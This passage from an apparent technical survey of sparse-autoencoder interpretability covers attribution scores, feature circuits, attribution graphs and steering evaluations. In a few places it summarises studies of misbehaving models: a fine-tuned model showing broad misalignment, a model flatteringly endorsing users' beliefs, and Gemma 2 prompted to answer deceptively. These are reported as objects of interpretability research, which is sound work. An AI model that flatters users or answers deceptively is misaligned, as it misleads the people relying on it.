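Some of the disagreement between runs may come from stopping training too early. In a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic, *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* found that reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, while agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs, to an average similarity of 0.73. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes part of the disagreement to the encoder and decoder being free to rotate independently, and improves agreement by aligning them.

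Features can also stop being active when the wording changes. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, paraphrased passages and checked whether active features stayed active. For rare features in TopK dictionaries for GPT-2, the share that stayed active fell from 64.5% with k = 32 to 49.7% with k = 128, even though reconstruction improved. Rare features often only just make the top k, so a small change can let another feature displace them. Adding a training term that keeps them ranked above competing features raised the share by 8.83 percentage points. But some rare features track wording rather than meaning, and those should change under paraphrase.

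### Concepts that need more than one direction

An SAE represents each feature as a single direction, but some concepts span more than one. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows that activations in Llama 3.1 8B form curved shapes for ages, temperatures and colours, and a circle for the days of the week. Moving an activation from the centre of the "Wednesday" cluster towards "Thursday" changed the model's answers smoothly, so the model seems to use these shapes.

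An SAE could describe such a circle with a few features that together span its plane, with coefficients that depend on the day, or with many local features that each cover one stretch of the circle. Bhalla and colleagues found that real SAEs mix the two, with some features covering narrow stretches and others overlapping them redundantly. We can therefore learn little about the concept from a single feature, and steering with it can push the activation off the circle.

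They present this as a partial defence of SAEs. If several sets of directions describe the same shape equally well, different runs can produce different dictionaries without any of them being wrong. On this view, many negative results come from interpreting features one at a time, and researchers should look for groups of features that belong together. The argument is plausible, but accepting it means giving up the idea that the individual feature is the natural unit to credit. An attribution method would have to identify the groups before scoring each as a whole.

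### The error term

When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the reconstructions from their 16-million-feature dictionary, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. The error term evidently contains a lot of information that the model uses.

A larger dictionary reduces the error but may never remove it. Gao and colleagues' measurements fitted a curve that levels off above zero much better than one that falls to zero. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found that a linear function of the original activation could predict between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, depending on the dictionary. Random noise would not be predictable like this. In the middle layers, the predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew, but the rest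 stayed about the same size for a given level of sparsity. Both parts increased the model's loss in proportion to their size.

Researchers have disagreed about whether SAE errors are unusually harmful. According to Engels and colleagues, an early study found that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction damaged predictions more than a random change of the same length. Later studies found no such gap when the random change pointed along the difference between two real activations. SAE errors therefore seem no more harmful than ordinary differences between activations. But ordinary differences also change a model's predictions, so attribution studies often treat the error term as a separate unit.

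### How researchers grade dictionaries

The simplest measure of a dictionary's quality is variance explained, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces. A good value at a given number of active features is necessary but not sufficient. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could give every possible activation its own feature, which would reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature at a time without explaining anything.

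Another common grade, loss recovered, does involve the model's predictions. Let H be the model's normal next-token loss, H* its loss with the reconstruction spliced in, and H₀ its loss with the activation set to zero. Then

loss recovered = (H₀ − H*) / (H₀ − H)

If these losses are 2.0, 2.2 and 12, the dictionary recovers 9.8/10 = 98%. The figure is high mainly because zeroing the residual stream increases the loss so much. The GPT-4 dictionary had a loss recovered of 98.2%, even though it reduced the model to the level of one trained with a tenth of the compute.

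*SAEBench* applies eight measures to more than 200 SAEs. Besides reconstruction, label quality and absorption, it tests whether a few features are enough to detect a known concept, and whether changing some features alters one concept without altering others. In one test, the edited model should place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs with better reconstruction were not reliably better on the other measures. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations slightly less well than the best designs but did better on most tests of separating concepts, at least with the usual numbers of active features.

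Chanin's (2026) audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, weakens some of this evidence. Two of the tests remove features and measure the effect on simple classifiers. When many features were removed at once, both tests gave SAEs lower scores the longer they trained, and Chanin recommends against using either. In a comparison of four similar Matryoshka designs, only seven of 34 measures could distinguish the designs with confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Matryoshka SAEs also did well on absorption, which the audit didn't cover, and on detecting concepts, so the case for them doesn't depend entirely on the two rejected tests. But small differences in score on this benchmark are weak evidence that one SAE is better than another.

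Even a reliable grade is little help in identifying which features produced a particular output. Variance explained and loss recovered are averages over large amounts of text, so a feature that activates on one token in 100,000 hardly affects either, even if it determines the answer whenever it is active. Loss recovered also tests the whole reconstruction, not the contribution of each feature. The Paris test comes closer to measuring the effects of features, because researchers change features and check the model's answer, but it covers only a set of chosen facts. For any other prediction, researchers have to score the dictionary's features on that prediction.

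## Applying gradient scores to dictionary features

To score a dictionary feature on a single prediction, we need to know how the output changes with the feature's coefficient. Raising the coefficient zᵢ slightly moves the activation x along the feature's decoder direction dᵢ, so the chain rule gives

∂m/∂zᵢ = ∇ₓm · dᵢ

The derivative of the output with respect to a feature's coefficient is the dot product of the activation gradient and the feature's decoder direction. Multiplying this derivative by the coefficient, or by the coefficient's difference from its baseline, gives the attribution score. One backward pass is enough for the whole dictionary, since each feature needs only one more dot product.

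In the toy model, the activation is (3, 1) and the weights are (0.5, 2), so gradient times activation gives the two coordinates 1.5 and 2. Suppose a dictionary describes the same activation as

(3, 1) = 2.25 × (1, 0) + 1.25 × (0.6, 0.8)

| Direction | Coefficient | Gradient along the direction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2.25 | 0.5 | 1.125 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1.25 | 0.3 + 1.6 = 1.9 | 2.375 |

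As with the dictionary in the first section, the total is still 3.5, but the choice of directions decides how the credit is divided.

The correct total is no evidence that the dictionary is a good one. An activation is always the sum of the dictionary's constant vector b, its active features and the error term. If all of these receive scores, the total equals the gradient times the activation whatever the directions are. A dictionary of random directions would pass this check too. (With a contrasting prompt as the baseline, b drops out because it is the same on both prompts.)

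### Sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used these scores to build circuits from dictionary features. They trained an SAE for every attention output, MLP output and residual stream layer in Pythia-70M, a small open six-layer model. They then rewrote each activation as a sum of features plus an error term that accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance.

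The error term is a unit in the circuit like any other, except that its activation is a vector. Its score is the dot product of the gradient with the change in the error between the two prompts. The circuit therefore shows how much of the behaviour depends on information the dictionaries don't capture.

The gradient calculation has to hold the error (the activation minus its reconstruction) constant. If the software recomputed the error after each change to a feature's coefficient, the error would cancel the change exactly and every feature would have a gradient of zero.

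Marks and colleagues ran the method on pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", with the difference in log-probability between "is" and "are" as the target. Attribution patching was accurate for most units but underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream, so they used integrated gradients with ten points. They kept every unit whose score exceeded a threshold, then scored the connections between those units.

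Some connections need a correction for double counting. Suppose a feature A in the residual stream affects a feature C one layer later, both directly and through an MLP feature B. Suppose also that the total derivative of C with respect to A is 0.9, the derivative of B with respect to A is 0.5, and the derivative of C with respect to B is 0.8. The path through B then accounts for 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the total, which leaves 0.5 for the direct connection from A to C.

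Marks and colleagues tested the circuits on four kinds of sentence in which a verb must agree with its subject, using mean ablation. On average, fewer than 100 units accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons (including coordinates of the residual stream) to account for half. They warn that this comparison is unfair, because a single error unit carries a whole vector. Removing the error units of the residual stream severely damaged performance, though removing those of the attention and MLP outputs did less harm.

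The opposite test is more convincing. Ablating a few of the circuit's features destroyed the model's ability to choose the right verb, even with every error term left in place, so the error terms evidently could not replace the missing features.

Circuits small enough for people to read are much less faithful. To keep the labelling manageable for sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until 86 units were left. Some of these features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect the start of the relative clause and help carry the subject's number to the end of the clause. This plausibly explains how the model avoids being misled by "managers", but the circuit's faithfulness is only 0.21, which Shi and colleagues also note as a limitation. The average results suggest a much higher value for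 a circuit of this size.

A practical test supports the labels more strongly. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but all the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women. The classifier learned to rely largely on gender. The researchers found a circuit of 67 features behind its answers, read through them, judged 55 irrelevant to profession and ablated those. The table shows the results on a balanced set of biographies, where the answers of a classifier that ignores gender should match gender about 50% of the time.

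| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Profession accuracy, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features ablated | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Ablated, then retrained on the same biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The ablation removed gender and improved accuracy on profession, which would not have happened if the scores had missed the important features or the labels had been badly wrong. The researchers could not try the same procedure with neurons because they could interpret almost none of them. But this is one classifier on a very small model, and gender is easy to recognise in a list of passages.

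They also ran the method without choosing the behaviours in advance, by grouping passages automatically and finding a circuit for each of thousands of groups. The circuit for one group, made up of sequences that count upwards, combined two mechanisms, although the passages had looked like examples of one. Some features move from any number to the next, while narrower ones recognise a particular repeated pattern, such as "A3" followed later by another "A".

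### Attribution graphs

The scores in a sparse feature circuit are still approximations, because attention, MLPs and layer normalisation lie between the features. *Circuit Tracing* avoids this by building a simplified copy of the model, called a local replacement model, for each prompt. In this copy, cross-layer transcoders replace the MLPs, while the attention weights and normalisation divisors keep their values from the original model's run on the prompt. A constant error term at each layer and position adds back whatever the transcoders failed to reconstruct, so the copy's output on that prompt exactly matches the original's.

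With those parts fixed, a feature's score before its threshold is a plain sum of contributions from earlier units:

contribution of s to t = (activation of s) × (derivative of t's score with respect to that activation)

Each contribution is again gradient times activation, but it is now exact within the copy because no nonlinear step lies between the two features. The attribution graph shows these contributions as connections between prompt tokens, active features, error terms and possible output tokens. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) provides a library that draws these graphs for popular open-weight models.

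Each contribution covers only a direct connection. To rank units by their total influence on the output, the researchers take the absolute value of every contribution and rescale the inputs to each unit so that they add up to 1. If A is the matrix of these shares, adding up the paths of every length gives

influence = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Suppose an output token receives 3 from a feature and 1 from an error term, and the feature receives 3 from the prompt's tokens and 1 from another error term. The feature's influence on the output is 3/4 = 0.75, and the influence of the prompt's tokens is 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56. The other 0.44 comes from error terms, which are unexplained. Because the calculation uses absolute values, a unit with high influence may have either raised or lowered the output.

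The graph's replacement score of 0.56 falls with every step that involves an error term. A more lenient score, 0.75 here, is the average share of each unit's inputs that is explained, with more weight given to influential units. *Circuit Tracing* calls this score completeness, but it is unrelated to the completeness of a circuit under ablation. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", a graph built with cross-layer transcoders had a replacement score of 0.61, while one built with a separate transcoder for each layer had 0.37. Their completeness scores were nearly the same, at 0.80 and 0.78.

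The raw graphs can have millions of connections, so the researchers keep only the most influential parts. This usually removes about nine tenths of the units and reduces the explained behaviour by about 20%. They then group features with similar roles by hand, because no automatic method worked well enough.

The graph for 36 + 59 in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku shows several parallel paths. Some features estimate the rough size of the sum, others determine from the 6 and the 9 that it ends in 5, and together they produce 95. The researchers checked this by reversing the sign of the features for the final 6, and the model confidently answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for the final 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91.

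Checks like this are essential. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses another graph for the same model, in which a "Texas" feature activates before the model names Austin as the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The paper argues that the graph is only a hypothesis about how the model gets from question to answer until someone intervenes on the features, and that such interventions are too laborious to apply at scale.

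### How closely the graphs match the model

The error terms guarantee that the copy's output matches the original's, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right. *Circuit Tracing* therefore also runs the transcoders without error terms or frozen attention. With 10 million features, their most likely next token matched the original 18-layer model's about half the time. The test used only prompts where the original model was right but had less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest tokens.

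Even a perfect match would not show that the transcoders work the way the model does, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out. *Circuit Tracing* tests the mechanism by ablating features in the original model and measuring the effects on later features. Over 20 prompts, the sizes of these effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graphs. Influence also predicted the effect on the model's output better than direct contributions or feature activations did.

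These are good results, but the ablations kept the attention weights frozen. The direct effect of one feature on another is then almost guaranteed by the arithmetic, so only the indirect effects are a real test. The rank correlation also does not account for whether an effect was positive or negative.

In a broader test, the researchers made the same small change in the copy and the original model and compared how their activations responded. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences then grew from layer to layer, especially in the size of the response, so a short path in a graph is more trustworthy than a long one. The researchers suspect that frozen normalisation is partly responsible, because the original model rescales its activations after a change and the copy does not.

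The interventions on individual graphs were also rather lenient tests. Setting a group of features to zero often had too little effect, so the researchers reversed the features' sign, sometimes also increasing their magnitude. They usually tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect. Such a test can confirm that a group of features pushes the output in the expected direction, but it provides little evidence about whether the graph's numbers are right.

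Freezing attention also hides why the model attends to one word rather than another, which can be among the most interesting steps. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it followed another "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph shows the model copying the letter B from the correct option, but not how it identified 1945 as correct.

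Error terms can hide even more. When a request for malware used scrambled spelling, nearly all the units on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what made the model refuse. The graphs also leave out inactive features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and recognising a name suppresses them. A graph for a question about Michael Jordan doesn't show these features, although their inactivity is part of why the model answers. The researchers found them by comparing the prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin". This is another case where a contrasting baseline reveals a unit that a baseline of zero would miss.

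### Finding the features behind misaligned answers

Dupre la Tour and Mossing use attribution without tracing a path. They score the features of one middle layer directly on the model's answer, which lets them search a dictionary of about 2 million features. Let g be the gradient of the loss on a completion with respect to the activation a at one token of the prompt, and let ā be the average activation over many prompts. The score is

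−(g · dᵢ) × ((a − ā) · dᵢ)

The minus sign is there because a lower loss means a more likely completion. They average this over the prompt's tokens.

For simplicity, the formula leaves out the encoder and uses the activation's projection onto the feature's direction instead of the feature's coefficient. The two can differ considerably. In the toy model, the projections onto (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) are 3 and 2.6, while the coefficients are 2.25 and 1.25. With a zero baseline and the logit difference as the target, the projections give scores of 1.5 and 4.94, which add up to 6.44 instead of 3.5. Each score is exactly the effect of removing that direction from the activation, but the directions overlap, so adding the scores counts their shared part twice. The scores are therefore suitable for ranking features but not for dividing the total effect among them.

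Dupre la Tour and Mossing isolate a behaviour by sampling a good and a bad completion of the same prompt, subtracting one attribution score from the other, and averaging the differences over many such pairs. They used 35 pairs to study a model whose fine-tuning on inaccurate health information had also caused unrelated misbehaviour, and 148 pairs to study a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have.

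In each case the researchers took the 100 features with the largest difference in attribution and steered with them one at a time. They tried to suppress the behaviour in the misaligned model and to induce it in a separate, well-behaved model. GPT-5 graded the results. For comparison, they repeated this with the 100 features whose activations differed most between the two models. More of the features chosen by attribution could steer the behaviour in either direction, and their average effect was larger.

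The same feature ranked highest by attribution in both cases. It promotes words such as "outrage" and "unacceptable", and steering with it produced provocative, aggressive text. It also increased misalignment (by 53%) and undesirable validation (by 40%) more than any other feature tested.

These results show that the method finds useful features, but they don't isolate the advantage of attribution over activation size, because the two selections also made different comparisons. Attribution compared two completions by one model, while the activation method compared two models. Fine-tuning can change many features unrelated to the behaviour, and a comparison between models would pick those up whichever score it used.

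There is no simple way to remove this difference. Both completions in a pair follow the same prompt, so the activations on the prompt's tokens are identical and subtracting them gives zero; only the gradient differs. A closer comparison would measure activations on the completions' tokens.

Steering is also an odd way to judge attribution, since Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend the plain gradient for steering. Their experiment did not include features chosen by gradient alone, so we can't tell how much the activation part of the score contributed.

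### When an intervention changes which features are active

Graphs of connections between the features of TopK SAEs have a further problem. The derivative describes how the encoder scores change but not how the selection changes. Suppose k is 2 and someone ablates a feature in the previous layer, which slightly changes the scores of three features in the next:

| Feature | Score before | Score after | Coefficient before | True coefficient after | Coefficient predicted by the graph |
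|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | 1.90 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

No score changes by more than 0.1, but C replaces B in the top two, so two coefficients jump by 1. The graph gives the correct scores but misses nearly all of the change because it keeps the set of selected features fixed.

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, zeroed single features in five public pairs of TopK SAEs for small Pythia models. This changed which features were selected in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. Features that entered or left the selection accounted for about three quarters or more of the squared change in coefficients.

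The proposed fix, the margin graph, adds the predicted change to every feature's score and then selects the top k again. On one pair of SAEs, this reduced the median error in the predicted coefficient change from 0.739 to 0.121, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting no change. At least for moderate numbers of interventions, the margin graph is no faster than rerunning that part of the model for each one. For 48 interventions on a graphics processor, it took 3.5 times as long.

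The margin graph's coefficients were more accurate than the ordinary graph's, but they predicted the model's output less accurately than the ordinary graph's did, and less accurately than assuming no change. Li inserted each graph's predicted coefficients into the model, kept the original error term and measured the change in the logit difference between singular and plural verbs. The average error was 0.285 for the margin graph, 0.146 for the ordinary graph and 0.237 for predicting no change.

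The error term causes this. In the example, swapping B for C changes the reconstruction a lot, but the activation barely moves. In the real model, the error term must therefore change too, cancelling most of the swap's effect. The margin graph predicts the swap but not the change in the error term. The ordinary graph leaves out both, and the two omissions roughly offset each other.

This weakens the case for treating the error term as a fixed remainder, as both sparse feature circuits and attribution graphs do. The error term matters even more over several steps, because a path made only of features loses any part of the change that passes through the error term. When Li predicted an intervention's effect two layers later through the features in between, the error was 0.884 with the ordinary graph and 0.999 with the margin graph. The error was 0.053 when Li carried the change through the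 residual stream without converting it to features along the way.

The problem is much smaller for SAEs that use ReLU, because their coefficients rise continuously from zero instead of jumping. For the one ReLU pair Li tested, the ordinary graph's median error was only 0.075. Marks and colleagues used SAEs of this type, so the changing selection probably did little harm to their circuits. The transcoders in *Circuit Tracing* use JumpReLU, whose coefficients jump at a threshold, but Li did not test any JumpReLU dictionaries. The output test also covered only one task and one pair of SAEs.

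The cutoff also helps explain why SAEs trained from different random seeds give different graphs. Li rewrote the graph from one SAE pair in terms of the features of another. This recovered 85% of the original graph (by squared size) using all of the second pair's features, but only 47% using just the features that pair had selected on the same text. Adding back the 10% of unselected features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the difference. Two graphs can therefore look more different than they are, because each leaves out features that only just missed selection.

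### An attempt to explain whole predictions in GPT-2

In a LessWrong forum post, David describes a project that tried to use the algorithm of Marks and colleagues to explain complete predictions by GPT-2 small. The project scored each feature by its coefficient times the gradient of the loss, then scored the connections between the top features. If the resulting circuit explained the prediction, the highest-scoring feature should at least promote the token the model predicted.

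| Prompt | Model's top token | What the top feature promotes |
|---|---|---|
| "Copyright (C" | ")" (82%) | Closing parentheses and forms of "be" |
| "The biggest name in basketball is Michael" | "Jordan" (81%) | Surnames of various people called Michael |
| "Make America Great" | "Again" (95%) | Capitalised transition words |
| "To be or not to be, that is the" | "question" (6%) | "Question" |
| "Good morning starshine, the Earth says" | "hello" (9%) | Code |

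David counts two successes, the closing parenthesis and "question". The surname feature is arguably a partial success, since it explains why the model produced a name but not why that name was Jordan.

The connections between features were even less informative. For each of the two successful prompts, two of the three earlier features with the strongest effects on the top feature had no clear meaning, and the third was about casual exclamations. Some of these features were the same for both prompts, although closing a parenthesis has little in common with completing a line of Shakespeare. Individual features often made sense, and ablating them had sensible effects, but the circuit did not explain why the model had activated them.

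The project used only five prompts, and its setting was harder than that of the verb experiments because it had no contrasting prompts. A feature that is active on almost any text could therefore still get a high score. A well-chosen contrast would have removed some of these features, perhaps including the ones that appeared in both circuits.

David concludes more broadly that ordinary SAEs describe each layer too locally for their features to form a full explanation, and that researchers need dictionaries that span layers. The main evidence is the addition circuit in *Circuit Tracing*, which reads like an algorithm. But the project did not try cross-layer transcoders on its own five prompts. Addition is also unusually easy to interpret, because researchers can plot a feature's activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and see exactly what it responds to. *Circuit Tracing* mislabelled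 several addition features when working from example passages alone, which are all that researchers have for a feature about Shakespeare or basketball.

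## Whether dictionary features that look relevant change the prediction

A dictionary feature can be strongly active on a prompt and have a label that fits the topic, but removing it may still have no effect on the output. The score that selected the feature may be misleading, or the dictionary may describe the model badly. Or both may be fine, and the model can reach the same answer another way.

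### Ranking by activation or by gradient

OpenAI's steering results left open how much of the benefit came from attribution, because the two sets of features came from different comparisons. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, ran a cleaner test. They ranked the features of one SAE in two ways, so only the score differed. Their method, GradSAE, gives each feature the score

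average over the prompt's tokens of (coefficient × gradient of the answer's logit with respect to the coefficient)

which is gradient times activation with a baseline of zero. The rival ranking uses the average coefficient and leaves out the gradient.

The researchers tested Google's Gemma 2 9B Instruct on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. They kept only the questions that the model answered correctly, set the top-ranked features to zero on every prompt token, and counted how many answers were still exactly right.

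| Features removed | Ranked by activation | Ranked by gradient times activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
| 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
| 20 | 85.5% | 39.5% |
| 30 | 75.4% | 37.8% |
| Half the number active on the last token | 53.4% | 30.6% |

Removing the lowest-ranked features left at least 98% of answers intact under either ranking, so replacing activations with reconstructions did not cause the damage. GradSAE had an advantage because its score estimates the effect that the experiment measures. But the gap is large, and it shows that many of the most active features contribute little to the answer. The features GradSAE found may not be specific to each question, because a feature the model needs to answer every question would also rank high.

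The same features were much less useful for producing a different answer. Shu and colleagues removed the top features for one question and inserted those for another question about the same passage. The model then gave the other question's answer at most 8.0% of the time with GradSAE and at most 4.6% with the activation ranking.

### Features that detect and features that drive

*Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes an SAE's encoder as the detecting part and its decoder as the generating part. What a feature detects need not match what it generates. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two separately, starting from the 20 tokens whose unembedding columns best fit a feature's decoder direction.

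The input score is the share of the tokens that activate the feature most strongly that are also on this list. For the output score, the researchers amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the highest-ranked token from the list. If that token has rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of V tokens, then

P = (1 − r/V) × p

output score = P with the feature amplified − P without

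Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so the factor in brackets is almost 1 for any token with a noticeable probability. In practice, the output score is the probability that the amplified feature gives to its best token.

One feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B activates on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Amplifying it moderately had no clear effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it produced fluent text about hair. In a sample of 100 features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models, features in the first half of the model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. Features in the last third tended to have high output scores and input scores near zero. Features between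 these layers tended to score low on both, and few features in any layer scored high on both.

Discarding features with low output scores made steering more successful. With the strictest filter, the average number of listed tokens in a short steered text rose from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4, while discarding features at random did not raise it significantly. This test is partly circular, because the output score and the measure of success count the same tokens. AxBench is a better test. In this steering benchmark, a language model rates the text from 0 to 2 on whether it expresses the intended concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. Filtering raised the average rating from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer of Gemma 2 9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another.

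Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold gain over the lower SAE scores in the original AxBench results. The gain over their own unfiltered runs is 1.9-fold in one layer and 1.2-fold in the other. The filtered averages also cover only the concepts whose features passed the filter. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07 in both layers.

Later results for the output score are mixed. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, select features by how much amplifying them changes

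C = −(1/k) Σ log p

where the sum runs over the k most likely next tokens. This needs no list of expected tokens, and steering scores were 52.5% higher than with the output score. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes a filter in which a language model judges each feature from descriptions of both its inputs and its effects. On Gemma 2 2B, averaged over different degrees of strictness, this filter scored 30.5% higher than the output score but only 23.2% higher than no filter. Filtering by output score was therefore about 6% worse than not filtering at all.

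A good label helps little in choosing features to steer with. Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs and compared how well each one's features were labelled with how well they steered. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.30, which means that the SAE with the better labels also steered better in about 65% of pairs, against 50% by chance. Among the features that steered best, the relationship disappeared.

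The output score measures what an amplified feature does on one neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and not how responsible the feature is for a prediction on other text. For example, a mid-layer feature that marks a subject as plural could determine whether the model predicts "is" or "are" by acting through later features, yet promote no particular token after the neutral prompt.

### One feature with different effects

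A feature can also affect the output on every prompt without changing it the same way each time. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature in many contexts and recorded how every logit changed. Their method, Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis, compares these changes, in part by averaging the cosine similarity between the changes in different contexts. This average is 1 if the feature always promotes the same mixture of tokens and near 0 if its effects are unrelated.

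In three types of SAE for Gemma 2 2B, few features had one consistent effect. Features involved in recalling which country a city is in more often had effects confined to a few directions. Features active in tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt mostly had scattered effects. A feature that helps with copying should have scattered effects, because the token it promotes depends on the word being copied. If we averaged its effect on any fixed token over many prompts, it would look irrelevant.

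Such features can still be essential. In one task, the model had to learn from examples in the prompt which label went with which random words. Hoang and colleagues selected the features that were active on at least 90% of the prompts, without using gradients or labels. Ablating all nine such features in the TopK SAE reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. The selected features did more damage than the controls in all twelve combinations of task and SAE, although for one ReLU dictionary the gap was small, with accuracy at 95.7% after ablating the selected features and 98.3% after ablating the controls. Activation can therefore be a useful guide when it recurs throughout a task, even though it was a poor guide to individual answers in the SQuAD experiment.

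### Scores for a probe, effects in the model

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about attribution scores. SHAP estimates each feature's Shapley value, which is the feature's average contribution to the output over every order in which the features could be switched from their baselines to their actual values.

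They took sentences from film reviews in the SST-2 dataset, ran them through GPT-2 small, and read the features of a layer 7 SAE at the last token. They used these features to train two probes to tell positive from negative reviews, a linear probe (76.1% accuracy) and a small neural network (73.5%). They then scored each feature's contribution to the probe's output with SHAP, integrated gradients, and gradient times the difference from a baseline.

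They measured the actual effects of 116 features by steering with one at a time and recording the change in GPT-2's logit difference between "wonderful" and "awful". The table shows the rank correlations between these effects and the scores averaged over sentences.

| Score | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| All three methods, linear probe | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Probe weight, linear probe | 0.10 | 0.41 |
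| SHAP, network probe | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated gradients, network probe | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Gradient times difference, network probe | 0.20 | −0.03 |

Only the correlations of 0.26 and above were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The three methods correlated much more strongly with one another, at 0.42 to 0.80 for the network probe. For the linear probe, they are the same formula, so they agree automatically. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is no evidence that they have found the features that matter.

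That conclusion is sound, but the experiment provides little evidence about whether the scores are accurate, because it compares scores for the probe's output with effects on GPT-2's output. With the linear probe, each sentence's score is exactly how much the probe's output would change if the feature moved to its baseline, so approximation error cannot explain the weak correlations. The most obvious explanation is that GPT-2's prediction of "wonderful" or "awful" does not depend on the same features as the probe's output. Xie and Al-Moubayed deliberately separated the probe from the model to test whether a feature affects the model and not just the probe. But none of their scores used the gradient of GPT-2's own logits, so the results are not evidence against attribution patching on dictionary features.

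Averaging the scores probably explains much of the failure on direction. For the linear probe, a feature's average score is

probe weight × (mean activation on 2,000 test sentences − mean activation on 100 background sentences)

Both sets of sentences come from the same dataset, so the difference in brackets is mostly sampling noise and its sign is close to random. Multiplying the weight by this difference makes the sign of the product close to random too, although the weight's sign alone predicted the direction of the effect fairly well. The weight is also the gradient of the linear probe's output, and the gradient is the right kind of score for steering.

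Scores for individual sentences matched the direction of the effect somewhat better than averaged scores did. Xie and Al-Moubayed ablated features on 100 sentences, looking only at those active in each sentence. The sentence's own SHAP scores had average correlations with the direction of the effect of 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the network probe, compared with −0.31 and −0.44 for the averaged scores. For the network probe, the averaged scores correlated better with the size of the effect, at 0.37 against 0.08.

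They also tested edits whose effect on sentiment was known in advance. In 100 pairs, they either deleted a sentence's only sentiment word or added a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence. They checked whether the scores ranked features changed by the edit above randomly chosen ones. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a changed feature outranks an unchanged one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. The AUROC was 0.792 for insertions and 0.520 for deletions. GPT-2's logit difference moved in the expected direction for 77% of deletions, so the deletions did affect the model's output.

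Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. A simpler possible explanation is that the inserted clause was always at the end of the sentence, close to the last token, where they read the activations, while a deleted word could have been anywhere. The features that responded to a deleted word may also no longer be active in the edited sentence, which leaves little for a score of that sentence to measure.

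In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) more directly compared the features a probe uses with those the model uses. They instructed Gemma 2 9B Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked SAE features by how closely their decoder directions aligned with an existing probe that detects whether a statement is true, and also by the average size of the gradient of the logit difference between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. The researchers then ablated sets of 16 features and counted how often the answer changed.

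| Features removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Chosen by a mask trained on probe alignment and activation | 17.6% |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| Largest gradient | 5.4% |
| Random | 0.8% |

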